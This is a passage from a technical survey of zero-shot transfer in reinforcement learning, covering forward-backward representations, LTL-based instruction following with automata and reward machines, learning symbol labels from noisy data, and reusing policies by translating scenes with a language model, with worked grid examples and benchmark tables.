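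On ten random tasks in a nine-by-nine grid, with nine features and noisy rewards, the agent could act optimally after about 100 to 150 steps. That isn't especially fast for a grid of 81 cells, but the agent had to walk to every reward it sampled. It explores only as finely as its features allow, so with one feature per block of cells, it had no reason to visit the far corners of a block. Every test reward was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the experiment didn't cover rewards that the features can't express.

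### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Some objectives depend on the overall pattern of visits and can't be expressed as a reward for each visit. Suppose an agent has one state and two buttons, and should press both equally often. If one button has a higher reward, the optimal policy always presses that one. If the rewards are equal, every mixture is optimal, not just the even one. A standard forward-backward agent picks one best action, so it may have no z that produces an even mixture.

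*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) adds a bonus for random actions during training and sets the bonus's strength by the length of z. The policy is completely random when z is zero and becomes deterministic as the length of z approaches 1. The paper proves that, for any differentiable objective, some z gives a policy as close to optimal as desired. The proof assumes exact training and enough dimensions, and doesn't provide a way to find that z. The agent therefore samples many candidates, predicts the visits for each and keeps the best.

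In the first test environment, a single move determines where the agent stays for the rest of the episode. With 1,024 candidates and a separate model to predict visits, the standard and new versions both scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards. When the task was to spread visits as evenly as possible, the standard version scored 0.37 and the new one 0.90. On a task with a constraint, they scored 0.00 and 0.65, but the new version's score varied greatly across the three training runs.

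For the simulated walker, most of the improvement was in the variety of actions, and the variety of places and postures increased much less. The entropy of its visits, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rose from 9.9 to 18.0 when calculated over states and actions together, but only from 12.6 to 14.0 over states alone.

### Searching for a better policy at test time

Several recent papers find that a trained model often contains a better policy than the one its formula for z selects. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an agent that moves inside a ring, using data that are dense near the inner edge and sparse near the outer one. The usual formula finds a z that fits the reward well where data are plentiful, even if the important part of the reward lies elsewhere. For rewards shaped like a square, two circles and a cross, the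 formula recovered only blurred versions. Another z in the same model reproduced the shapes much more sharply.

To find a better z, Asadulaev and colleagues use F and B to predict the ratio between how often a policy would visit each recorded state and how often that state appears in the data. Weighting the recorded rewards by this ratio gives an estimate of the policy's return. They start from the usual z and improve it by gradient ascent, with penalties for moving too far from the start or relying too heavily on a few recorded states. The networks don't change, but this much optimisation goes beyond stricter definitions of zero-shot transfer.

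On 16 tasks with simulated bodies, searching for z raised the average return from 592.5 to 627.2, about 6%. LoLA, a 2025 method that improves z by running short episodes in the environment, reached 616.9. ReLA, which also learns a correction to the value function from new experience, reached 585.8, slightly below the original model. Results varied widely between bodies. ReLA did best on the quadruped, and TD-JEPA, another recent model, did best on the cheetah, although its overall average was only 553.2. On eight harder navigation and manipulation tasks, searching for z raised the average success rate only from 0.45 to 0.47, and the unmodified z was better on three of them.

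Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, search the same kind of space for a repertoire of policies. They divide possible behaviours into a grid of 2,500 types and look for the best z of each type, so that a robot with a damaged leg, for example, could switch to a gait that doesn't need that leg. The search mutates z, a vector of 50 numbers, and keeps the trained networks fixed. On tasks with rare rewards, this method found many good policies, while every tested method that searched directly over network weights almost completely failed.

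Its results also stopped improving much earlier in pretraining than the model's zero-shot performance did, which suggests that the model learns useful behaviours before the formula for z can reliably select them. But each search runs 200,000 full episodes, so it is better suited to preparing a repertoire of behaviours in a simulator than to an agent that has just received a new reward.

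## Following unseen instructions made of ordered steps

The Boolean Task Algebra can't express an ordered instruction such as "deliver coffee, then collect mail, never step on the decorations". To follow it, the agent must know which steps it has completed and what to avoid in the meantime. Several designs let an agent follow new instructions like this without learning each one from scratch. They differ in what they store and in whether the agent considers later steps when choosing how to carry out the current one. This section assumes the agent has a correct labelling function, so it always knows which symbols are true.

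### From a sentence to an automaton

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about time to "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). F p means that p is true at some point, G p that it is always true, and X p that it is true at the next step. p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true. The instruction can be written as

F(coffee ∧ X F(desk ∧ X F mail)) ∧ G ¬decoration.

Each X makes the next item come strictly later. Software such as Spot translates a formula like this into a finite automaton, a small machine that changes state when certain symbols become true:

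| State | coffee | desk | mail | decoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no coffee yet | go to 1 | stay | stay | fail |
| 1: carrying coffee | stay | go to 2 | stay | fail |
| 2: coffee delivered | stay | stay | done | fail |

The symbol "desk" is true whenever the agent is at the desk, so only the automaton's state distinguishes a delivery from a visit. A reward machine is an automaton with a reward on each transition, here 1 for reaching "done" and 0 otherwise. Like the record of completed subgoals, the automaton's state supplies the memory that makes the task an MDP again. The automaton contains symbols but no cells, so it stays the same when the coffee machine moves.

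A finite walk cannot confirm that the agent will never step on a decoration, but if episodes end, the agent satisfies the instruction by reaching "done" without stepping on one. Endless instructions, such as "keep bringing coffee to the desk", need a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often.

In *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues build reward machines from a symbolic planner's output rather than from a formula. A plan with a fixed order becomes a chain of states, while a plan whose order is partly free needs a state for each possible set of completed steps. The agent then learns which of its stored skills to use, choosing only among those that advance some version of the plan. On unseen tasks, this method gave good policies after very little training and did better than following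 one fixed plan.

### Why the nearest coffee machine can be the wrong one

The automaton doesn't contain any distances. On the following map, the agent moves one cell at a time in the four grid directions:

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | coffee | | start | | decoration | coffee | | desk | mail |
| Bottom row | | | | | | | | | |

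The western coffee machine is two moves away. The eastern one is three moves away in a straight line, but five if the agent goes around the decoration. An agent that always takes the nearest subgoal uses the western machine, then needs nine moves to reach the desk and one more to reach the mail, for a total of 12. Using the eastern machine takes 8 moves: five to the coffee, two to the desk and one to the mail.

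The agent can also get stuck. Suppose column 0 lies below a ledge that the agent can drop off but not climb. The agent then gets its coffee after two moves but can never deliver it. It hasn't broken any rule, and the automaton still has a transition from state 1 to state 2, but the agent can't make that transition from where it is.

### One stored option for each subgoal

*The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) stores one option, a policy with a stopping rule, for each subgoal. A subgoal has to be a single state, so the two coffee machines are separate subgoals, and either one satisfies the instruction. The agent learns the options without any automaton and records the total reward for running each one from every state. Given an instruction, it computes a meta-policy by value iteration over the combinations of cell and automaton state. The meta-policy determines the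 next option. With a reward of −1 per move, the total is −12 for the western machine and −8 for the eastern one, so the agent goes east.

Finding a meta-policy for a new task requires planning at test time but no new experience. In tests on a delivery grid, a two-jointed arm and a simulated robot that packs a lunchbox, the agent needed 10 to 50 retraining steps to find one, compared with tens of thousands to learn the original policy. A version that used Q-learning instead of value iteration needed about 50 to 250. A greedy agent that always chose the next subgoal with the smallest penalty needed no retraining, but it earned less reward on tasks that offered a choice.

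Policies learned directly from a reward machine don't transfer this way. Each automaton state has its own policy, and the one for "no coffee yet" goes east only because the desk comes next. But on the continuous tasks, these policies eventually collected more reward than the stored options. The subgoals there were small regions rather than single points, and a policy trained on the whole task can pass through a region however suits the next movement.

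Araki and colleagues turn prohibitions into penalties that the agent takes into account when it learns the options. Crossing the decoration on the way to the eastern machine saves two moves, so if the penalty for breaking it is less than 2, the agent learns to walk over it. Because the options already include the prohibitions, the list of things to achieve can change freely, but a new prohibition such as "never enter the kitchen" may require new options.

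The agent provably satisfies the instruction and earns as much as the best possible policy if every option is certain to reach its subgoal and the automaton can always be completed. One way to ensure this is to make every reward negative and end the episode only at the goal, so that wandering forever gives a total reward of minus infinity. An unreachable subgoal then also has a value of minus infinity, and the planner avoids it if the instruction offers an alternative. But the agent may keep trying to get through a passage that someone blocked after training.

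The optimality result also fails when moves are random and the instruction allows a choice of subgoals, because an option runs until it reaches its own subgoal. Suppose the agent can use either machine A or machine B, and its first move leaves it one step from one machine and ten from the other, with each machine equally likely to be the nearer one. Committing to a machine before that move takes 1 + (1 + 10)/2 = 6.5 moves on average, while choosing the nearer machine after it takes 2 in total.

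### Policies that keep several exits open

Kuric, Infante and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks*, avoid this loss by using successor features. They call each place where a symbol becomes true an exit, and give each exit a feature that equals 1 on arrival there. A policy's successor features are then the discounted probabilities of leaving by each exit. The agent stores a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every weighting of the exits. One of these policies delays choosing a coffee machine until it is clear which is nearer.

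For a new instruction, the agent only has to work out how much each exit is worth in each automaton state. Let w_j(u) be the value of arriving at exit e_j when the automaton is in state u. It is 1 if the arrival completes the instruction. Otherwise, if the arrival changes the automaton's state to u′,

w_j(u) = max over a and π of ψ^π(e_j, a) · w(u′).

Suppose every move on the map multiplies later value by 0.9. This adds one factor of 0.9 to the count used in the earlier corridor examples, so that the values of successive legs multiply correctly. Arriving at the mail in state 2 is worth 1. Arriving at the desk in state 1 is worth 0.9, because the mail is one move away. In state 0, arriving at the eastern coffee machine is worth 0.9² × 0.9 = 0.729, and arriving at the western one is worth 0.9⁹ × 0.9 = 0.349. Going east from the start is therefore worth 0.9⁵ × 0.729 = 0.430, and going west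 is worth 0.9² × 0.349 = 0.282.

The agent calculates 12 weights, one for each of the four exits in each of the three unfinished states, instead of values for all 54 combinations of cell and automaton state. It then acts by generalised policy improvement, choosing again after every move. Kuric and colleagues prove that the result is optimal, even if moves are random, provided the stored set is complete. That set can be very large. The method also assumes that no two symbols are true at the same time.

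An exit that was already unreachable during training causes little trouble, because its discounted probability is zero and it adds nothing to any plan. With the ledge in place, for example, the western machine's weight in state 0 drops to zero and the agent still goes east. A value of zero at the start means the instruction is impossible in that environment, which the Boolean operators could not show.

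### A composed skill for each automaton state

An option that learned the shortest way to the coffee machine crosses the decoration, and the agent can't prevent that by running its options in a different order. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) lets the agent add a prohibition after training. It uses extended value functions, as in the Boolean Task Algebra, but the state also records whether the agent has broken a constraint during the current step of the instruction. Reaching the coffee with all decorations intact is then a different goal from reaching it after breaking one, and "coffee and not broken" selects the first.

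The designer must choose the possible constraints before training, and each constraint doubles the number of records to combine with the ordinary states. The agent normally needs one value function for each symbol and each constraint. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also apply their goal-set method to Skill Machines, which makes composing the skills faster.

When given an instruction, the agent runs value iteration on the reward machine alone to find, in each state, the most valuable transition to pursue and the worthless ones to avoid. In state 0 it then composes the skill "coffee and no broken decoration", in state 1 "desk and no broken decoration", and so on. This planning is very quick, but the reward machine contains no distances, so the agent walks to the western coffee machine and takes 12 moves. Each leg is as short as possible, which is known as recursive optimality, but the whole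 route is not the shortest one available.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the agent satisfies the instruction if it can make every transition of the reward machine from every state of the environment. The ledge violates this condition, and the agent gets stuck below it. The planning step can also select a transition that is impossible in this office even when the reward machine has another that is possible.

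In the office grid, the method used 11 value functions, which the agent learned in 100,000 steps. The longest of the four test instructions was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while people were in the office, then patrol four rooms, without ever breaking a decoration. Over 60 runs, the composed skills were close to optimal with no training on the instructions, whereas ordinary Q-learning failed completely on the longest one. When the composed skills weren't already optimal, using them as a starting point for Q-learning gave the best results. In the video game with coloured objects, the composed skills were also nearly optimal on average, but small errors in the learned values sometimes accumulated and made the agent fail the hardest instructions.

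### Networks that take the instruction as input

*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains one network that receives both the instruction and the current observation. As the agent makes progress, a fixed rule reduces the formula to what remains to be done. After the agent picks up the coffee, the formula becomes F(desk ∧ X F mail) ∧ G ¬decoration. The agent doesn't plan at test time. It trains on instructions drawn from sets of up to about 10³⁹, and the network has to generalise to instructions it hasn't seen. Because the network receives the whole remaining instruction, it could learn to prefer the eastern coffee machine, but nothing guarantees that it will satisfy an unfamiliar instruction, let alone optimally. It also has no mechanism for giving up on an unreachable subgoal.

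These networks handle moved objects better than options tied to one cell. The standard test environments place objects at random in every episode, so moving the coffee machine only creates another layout, and the agent can find the machine in its observations.

Later designs break the instruction into subgoals but also give the network information about what comes next. In *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022), the policy for each subgoal also takes the later subgoals as input, so the agent may choose a different coffee machine for "coffee, then desk" than for "coffee" alone. Training starts with single subgoals and moves to longer sequences when the success rate is high enough. *DeepLTL* (2024), by Jackermeier and Abate, searches the Büchi automaton for paths that satisfy the instruction and gives the network a sequence of what to reach and avoid at each step.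 This search is a form of planning over the automaton, but not over the map.

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue in *One Subgoal at a Time* that looking ahead through a sequence of subgoals makes generalisation harder. With ten possible subgoals, there are ten sequences of length one but a million of length six, so a new instruction will often contain a sequence unlike any in training. Their method, GenZ-LTL, trains on one subgoal at a time, such as "reach coffee and avoid decorations". At test time, it searches the automaton for possible next subgoals and uses learned values to pick one.

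GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a constraint rather than a penalty. Alongside the usual value function, it learns a second one that estimates the worst future violation. Training maximises the reward only among behaviours for which this estimate stays in the safe range, so succeeding quickly can't make up for entering a state that should be avoided.

GenZ-LTL also simplifies the network's input. The test robot has a set of distance readings for each colour of region. GenZ-LTL keeps the readings for the target colour and merges those for all forbidden colours into a single set, using the shortest distance in each direction. The network therefore receives one set of readings for the target and one for everything to avoid, so making a different colour the target requires no new skill.

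If the agent spends much longer on a subgoal than it ever needed after training had converged, it marks the subgoal as unreachable and tries another. If none is left, it reports failure. Guo and colleagues note that the instruction may still have been possible, because an earlier choice may have ruled out the solution. On the map, nothing in GenZ-LTL favors the eastern machine, and a timeout can't help once the agent is below the ledge.

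### How GenZ-LTL compares with earlier methods

Guo and colleagues used two environments. LetterWorld is a seven-by-seven grid with 12 letters, each in two random places. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot steers among randomly placed regions of four colours. The researchers trained every method for 15 million steps and tested it on 16 complex instructions. Eight came from the DeepLTL experiments, and eight were new, with longer sequences and more prohibitions. The table gives the average success rate over five training runs, with 100 attempts per instruction in each.

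| Method | LetterWorld, earlier instructions | LetterWorld, harder | ZoneEnv, earlier instructions | ZoneEnv, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 62% | 24% | 57% | 12% |
| GCRL-LTL | 87% | 65% | 88% | 70% |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 76% | 91% | 87% |
| RAD-embeddings | 90% | 82% | 94% | 70% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 95% | 99% | 98% |

(GCRL-LTL picks a sequence of subgoals with a heuristic, and RAD-embeddings gives the network a pretrained summary of the automaton.)

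Looking ahead did save DeepLTL time on familiar sequences. On the earlier ZoneEnv instructions, its successful attempts took 220 steps on average, compared with 255 for GenZ-LTL. On the harder instructions, DeepLTL was slower, averaging 505 steps compared with 409 for GenZ-LTL.

The methods differed more in safety on instructions that never end. In one test, the robot had to keep visiting blue and green regions without ever touching yellow or magenta, in episodes ten times as long as in training. GenZ-LTL broke the rule in 7% of attempts, DeepLTL in 39% and GCRL-LTL in 37%. In another test, the robot could satisfy the instruction by reaching either an overlap of blue and green or a magenta region, but blue and green never overlapped. The other methods often got stuck looking for the overlap, while GenZ-LTL could switch to magenta.

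GenZ-LTL also worked with colours it had never trained on. Its success rate on six-step instructions was 96% with the original four colours and 93% with ten. This works only because the robot senses every colour in the same way. A symbol for the robot's own speed, for example, would need new training.

GenZ-LTL succeeded in 95% of attempts on the earlier ZoneEnv instructions and DeepLTL in 9% when a four-legged robot replaced the simple one. Much of this gap may come from how well each method learned to walk, since a fall ended the episode and only GenZ-LTL treated falling as a constraint.

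These results strongly support GenZ-LTL as a whole but are weaker evidence against looking ahead, because GenZ-LTL also has the safety constraint and the simplified observations, and Guo and colleagues didn't test a version that combines both with information about later subgoals. Neither environment has one-way passages like the ledge, also, so a short-sighted choice usually adds some steps and rarely makes the instruction impossible to complete.

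Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, point out that earlier methods struggle when several symbols can be true at once and interact. They describe each step as a Boolean formula, such as "coffee and not decoration", encode it with a graph neural network, and show the advantage of this approach in a chess-based environment. In a 2026 paper with the same title, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues add an attention mechanism that lets the policy take future subgoals into account, and report better results than existing methods in several environments. *SpecRLBench* (2026) provides a shared benchmark for how well such agents generalise to new instructions.

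## When the link between symbols and the world must be learned

A robot with a camera must recognise the coffee machine in an image to determine that "coffee" is true, and it will sometimes be wrong. A policy that follows every new instruction perfectly when its labels are correct can then fail because part of its input is false, even though neither the policy nor the environment has changed.

Suppose the robot has to deliver coffee and then collect the mail, and it mistakes a printer for the coffee machine. The automaton that tracks the task moves to the state "carrying coffee". The policy chooses the best actions for that state, so the robot walks to the desk with nothing to deliver and then fetches the mail. The automaton ends in "done", and later observations cannot correct the error. A missed detection usually does less harm. The automaton stays in "no coffee yet", so the robot stays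 near the machine and may recognise it the next time it looks.

### How recognition errors add up

If the robot recognises each of five ordered subgoals correctly with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent, it tracks the whole sequence correctly with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774. To track 95% of sequences correctly, it would need to recognise each subgoal correctly about 99% of the time. If the errors aren't independent, the probability of tracking the whole sequence can be anywhere from 0.75, if no two errors ever occur in the same run, to 0.95, if they always occur together, for example because poor lighting makes the robot misrecognise all five subgoals.

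This calculation counts only the moments when the robot is at a subgoal. The robot can also detect coffee where there is none, at any step. If the chance of a false alarm is 1% per step, the robot completes a 60-step walk without one only 55% of the time. The same instruction is therefore harder to track in a larger building, where walks are longer.

False alarms matter most for rare symbols. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* works through an office of 108 cells, two of which have coffee. The sensor detects coffee 99% of the time when it is there and stays silent 99% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a detection is real is

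(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) = 0.65.

If a symbol is true in only one cell, a detection from the same sensor has a 0.48 probability of being real, so it is more likely to be false. To raise this probability to 0.8 for coffee, the sensor would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

### Acting on uncertain labels

In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) examine several ways to act when the labels are uncertain. With thresholding, the agent treats a symbol as true if its estimated probability is at least 0.5. The policy then receives a single reward-machine state without its uncertainty. With belief updating, the agent keeps a probability for each reward-machine state, and the policy takes these probabilities as input. A robot that is only 65% sure it has coffee could then learn to try the second coffee machine before walking to the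 desk.

Belief updating usually assumes that every reading is independent evidence, which can make the agent far too confident. In the office example, the robot's belief that it has coffee is 0.65 after one detection. If it then pushes against a wall and stays in the same cell, two more identical readings raise the belief to 0.88 and then 0.96, although the robot has learned nothing new. In an example from Li and colleagues, a cleaning robot is outside a kitchen where each chore has a one-in-three chance of already being done. After t steps in the corridor, belief updating puts the probability that someone has washed the dishes at 1 − (2/3)^t. That is 87% after five steps, while the true probability is still one in three.

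A different problem with thresholding is that training can reward the agent for avoiding evidence. In another example, a car must drive through an intersection without crossing on red, but it can only see forwards. If it reverses through, it can't see the light. If the light is green more often than red, the most likely label is then always "did not cross on red", so the agent has an incentive to reverse through without waiting. A more accurate labelling function wouldn't help, since that label is already the best guess from what the car can see.

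Li and colleagues proposed predicting the reward machine's state directly from what the agent has seen and done, rather than estimating each symbol separately. Such a predictor can learn, for instance, that repeated readings from the same place add no evidence. However, it works for only one reward machine, so transferring to a new instruction requires a new predictor, whereas a labelling function can serve any instruction that uses the same symbols. A 2024 version of this approach also needs correct labels during training.

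### Learning symbols from labelled recordings

The most direct way to learn a labelling function is to collect recordings, label which symbols are true at each moment, and train a classifier for each symbol. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues did this in two simulated environments. In GeoGrid, the agent sees an image of an eight-by-eight grid with six coloured circles and triangles in random places. The recordings were 5,000 random walks of 100 steps each. In DrawerWorld, a robot arm can open two drawers and lift three boxes, and the researchers steered it by hand to make 350 recordings.

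The learned labels can be reused with any reward machine built from the same symbols, but the policy can't. For each new task, the agent trained a new policy for 2.5 to 20 million steps, using rewards calculated from the learned labels. The researchers then scored the policy with the true labels, so a policy that earned its rewards only through labeling mistakes would score badly.

In GeoGrid, the agent's own rewards were nearly the same as the true ones. It scored 1.00 out of 1 both for visiting three triangles in order and for visiting three colours while avoiding triangles, and 0.94 on a task with more complicated ordering rules. In DrawerWorld, it scored 0.61 out of 1 for finding a green box, opening the drawer first if necessary, and lifting it. It also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no recording involved handling more than one. For two tasks that consist of repeating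 something as often as possible, the only available ceiling is the best return the researchers knew of. This agent achieved that return itself, so its scores on those tasks don't show how much the learned labels reduced performance.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the rewards of the same tasks directly, without symbols. In DrawerWorld, the resulting policy earned a high return under the network's predicted rewards but almost none under the true labels. Learning the symbols separately works better here because the recordings contain many examples of each symbol but few or none of each complete task.

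To speed up training, the agent also learned from the recordings how close it was to making each symbol true or false. It combined these estimates using minimum and maximum, as in the Boolean task algebra, and used the result as a shaping potential. Errors in a potential do not change which policy is optimal, so rough estimates are safer here than in an agent that acts on them directly. However, the researchers found that training went much better without the discount factor in the shaping term. Strictly speaking, leaving it out breaks the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, because it adds a small bonus for being in states with a high potential.

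### Learning symbols from rewards alone

Pannacci and colleagues don't use labels for individual time steps. Their agent gets an LTL instruction and a stream of images. It receives a reward of 1 when it has satisfied the instruction, −1 when it has made success impossible, and 0 otherwise. If the instruction is to avoid lava and the agent receives −1, the latest image must show it on lava. If the instruction is "egg, then pickaxe, then door" and it receives 1, the latest image must show the door, and earlier images must show the egg and then the pickaxe.

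A neural network can learn from such clues if the automaton accepts probabilities. For each image, the network estimates the probability of each symbol. The automaton uses these estimates to calculate the probability of being in each of its states, and from that it predicts the reward at every step. Training compares the predicted rewards with the actual ones and passes the error back through the automaton to the network.

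A single instruction often leaves the symbols ambiguous. If the instruction is to visit the egg and the pickaxe in either order, a network that swaps the two names still predicts every reward correctly. It gets some rewards wrong once a second instruction requires the egg before the pickaxe. Pannacci and colleagues trained on 10,000 instructions, using the same network to recognize the symbols in all of them. At the same time, they trained a policy based on LTL2Action, which takes as input the part of the instruction not yet completed.

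They tested it in a Minecraft-like grid and in FlatWorld, where the agent moves continuously among coloured circles. Both environments place the items at random in every episode. The table gives the average return over five training runs, with 1,000 episodes in each. The last column gives the results of an earlier method by Kuo and colleagues, which also works without known labels.

| Environment and instructions | Learned labels | Known labels | Earlier method |
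|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, parallel sequences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| – longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| – more sequences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.842 |
| Grid, with something to avoid | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| – longer sequences | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| – more sequences | 0.962 | 0.964 | −0.012 |
| FlatWorld, parallel sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| – longer sequences | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.805 |
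| – more sequences | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
| FlatWorld, with something to avoid | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

The rows for longer or more sequences are zero-shot tests on instructions more complex than any in training. In the grid, learning the labels barely reduced performance, and the network had learned them after about 5% of training. In FlatWorld, the network's label accuracy passed 95% but never reached 100%, because it is hard to judge from an image exactly when the agent has entered a circle. Learned labels reduced performance most in FlatWorld, by 0.053 on instructions with more sequences.

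That is much less than the worked example with five subgoals might suggest. Many of the errors probably happen at the edge of a circle, where the agent's next step takes it further in and gives the network an easier image. Accuracy on a single image can therefore be much lower than accuracy over a whole visit.

In the last row, the network still passed 95% accuracy, but no policy learned to avoid a circle reliably. This happened even with known labels, so the labels did not cause the failure.

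The method assumes that exactly one symbol is true at a time and that the new tasks look and work the same way as the training tasks. The rewards must also come from a source with access to the truth, such as a person who judges whether each attempt succeeded, which takes much less work than labelling every image.

### Learning the task itself from noisy labels

Sometimes the reward machine must also be learned. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the agent learns it from labels that are only probably right. The agent uses the label probabilities to sample ten possible versions of each recorded episode. A logic-programming system then searches for a simple reward machine that explains most of these versions, and it can ignore the unlikely ones. The agent always knows whether an episode ended in success or failure. If the outcomes it inferred differ from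 the known ones too often, it learns a new machine and starts training its policy again.

The experiments used the office grid and WaterWorld, where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a set order. The researchers set the probability that a detection was real to 100%, 90% or 80%. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first symbol in the task was noisy. The agent solved nearly all the tasks at every level and usually matched an agent that had the correct machine and the same noisy sensors. The exception was visiting four places in order at 80%, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. A method that assumed every label was correct solved the office tasks when the labels were perfect, but its performance dropped sharply when they were noisy.

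Labelling errors do more harm in longer sequences. At 80% labelling accuracy, agents did well with up to three places, began to do worse at four and mostly failed at five. The learner needs records of successful runs without labelling errors, and these become exponentially rarer as the sequence grows. If each subgoal independently had an 80% chance of being labelled correctly, only about a third of successful five-step runs would be recorded without error.

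When every sensor was noisy, the learned machine did better on the coffee task than the correct one. Small false-alarm probabilities gradually raised the correct machine's belief that the task was finished, and the episode stopped once this belief plus the belief that the task had failed reached 0.5. The learned machine's belief that the task was finished rose more slowly. A correct description of the task is therefore not always the best one to use when labels are unreliable.

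In the same task, thresholding was sensitive to the cutoff. When a detection was 80% likely to be real, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection and the agent learned nothing. These agents trained a separate policy for each task, so the results concern robustness to noise, not zero-shot transfer.

### Translating the new scene into old terms

An agent can keep its old policy and change what the policy sees, instead of learning what the new scene means. *ASPECT* (Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) does this with a language model. Suppose a policy has learned to pick up a blue box, and the new task is to pick up a yellow duck. At each step, the agent gets a caption of the current view, such as "a yellow duckie is 1.0 units away, 34.3 degrees to the left". The language model is given both tasks and rewrites the caption with "blue box" in place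 of "yellow duckie". An image generator then redraws the view to match the new caption while keeping the original layout, so the policy sees a blue box and moves to pick it up.

To keep the layout separate from the objects, the generator trains against a second network that learns to recover the caption from the layout code. If that network succeeds, the code still contains information about the objects, and the generator has to remove it.

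The researchers tested *ASPECT* in a flat grid (MiniGrid), a three-dimensional room seen from the agent's viewpoint (MiniWorld), and a task with fragile objects, where the agent receives a list of features instead of an image. The table shows the number of successes out of ten, averaged over five runs. Brief fine-tuning means 50,000 extra training steps in MiniGrid, 20,000 in MiniWorld and 10,000 in the fragile-object task.

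| Test | Unchanged policy | ASPECT | Brief fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, new object | 0.0 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| MiniWorld, new object | 2.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Fragile objects, weights swapped | 2.8 | 9.6 | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| MiniGrid, new object, old target forbidden | 0.0 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| MiniWorld, new object, old target forbidden | 2.8 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 9.8 |

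When the old target was forbidden, the unchanged policy still picked it up 7.2 times out of ten in MiniGrid and 8.2 in MiniWorld. *ASPECT* reduced this to 0.4 and 0.2 by redrawing the old target as a green ball, which the policy had learned to avoid. New wall and floor textures made little difference. With them, *ASPECT* scored 8.8 in MiniWorld, compared with 3.2 for the unchanged policy and 9.2 for a fully fine-tuned one.

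These tests largely leave out recognition errors because the captions came from each object's true type and location, so the agent in effect had a known labelling function. In a further test in MiniWorld, a vision-language model wrote the captions, and the scores were between 8.4 and 8.6. But the model also received the true types and locations, and the researchers regenerated or corrected inaccurate captions. The test therefore shows that the method works with varied wording, but not that it works when one object is mistaken for another.

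### When a translation keeps the best action

Palattuparambil and colleagues describe a state as a layout u and an identity v, such as "duck". A translation Φ replaces each new identity with an old one and leaves the layout alone. The translation is valid if every action has the same reward and consequences in (u, v) as in (u, Φ(v)). A valid translation is an MDP homomorphism, like the relabellings that let an agent reuse a policy in a mirror-image office. The old policy, applied to the translated state, therefore does exactly as well as it did from the corresponding old state.

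Their definition compares probabilities one state at a time, so unlike the general form of a homomorphism, it doesn't cover translations that merge two identities, such as a duck and a teapot that both become "blue box".

They also bound the loss from imperfect redrawing. If each redrawn state is within a distance ε of the ideal one, the loss is at most

2LQε/(1 − γ),

where Q is the largest action value and L measures how quickly the policy's action probabilities change as the picture changes. With γ = 0.99 and Q = 1, a picture error that changes the action probabilities by only half a percentage point (Lε = 0.005) already gives a bound of 1, which is as large as the largest value. The bound also excludes policies that always take the highest-valued action, because they can switch abruptly between two nearly identical pictures. In practice, the generator sometimes distorted objects very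 close to the camera or left the translated object out of the picture.

The bound assumes that a valid translation exists, so it doesn't cover objects that look equivalent but behave differently. In the fragile-object task, the policy had learned to lift a light circle gently and a heavy square firmly, and then had to lift a heavy circle and a light square. Matching the objects by weight works, but matching them by shape would present the light square to the policy as the heavy one, and the policy would grip it too hard and break it. The language model could choose the correct match because its input text described how the objects respond to force. Without such a description, the match for an unfamiliar object would have to be based on its name or appearance. If that match were wrong, redrawing the picture perfectly would only make the policy more certain to apply the wrong force.

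A translation can also preserve how to handle objects but lose the information needed to choose between them. Suppose the seven-cell corridor has a duck worth 1 in cell 0 and a teapot worth 1.5 in cell 6, and the language model translates both as the blue box from the old policy's training. From cell 2, the policy goes to the duck, which is nearer, for a return of 0.9, although going to the teapot would return 1.094. The agent can pick up either object, but the translation has removed the difference in reward it needed to choose the teapot.

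## Choosing a method and testing it before use

The choice of method for a new task depends on what has changed and what the agent stored beforehand. The table below assumes that the agent's labels, features and stored values are correct.

| Method | What may change | What must stay fixed | Computation at test time | Guarantee | Cost in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged policy | Rewards inside the policy's cone | Transition probabilities, except for scaling and shaping | None to act, one policy evaluation to check | Optimal inside the cone, bounded loss outside it | One policy |
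| Re-pointed plan | Locations of the subgoals | Transitions, ordering rules, which subgoals lead to which | New pointers, plus a small calculation to find the best order | If moves are deterministic, completes the task; also optimal if all distances change equally | One policy for every possible location |
| Successor features with GPI | Weights of the features | Transitions, features | A regression for the weights, then a comparison of all stored policies at every step | No worse than the best stored policy | A library of policies and their successor features |
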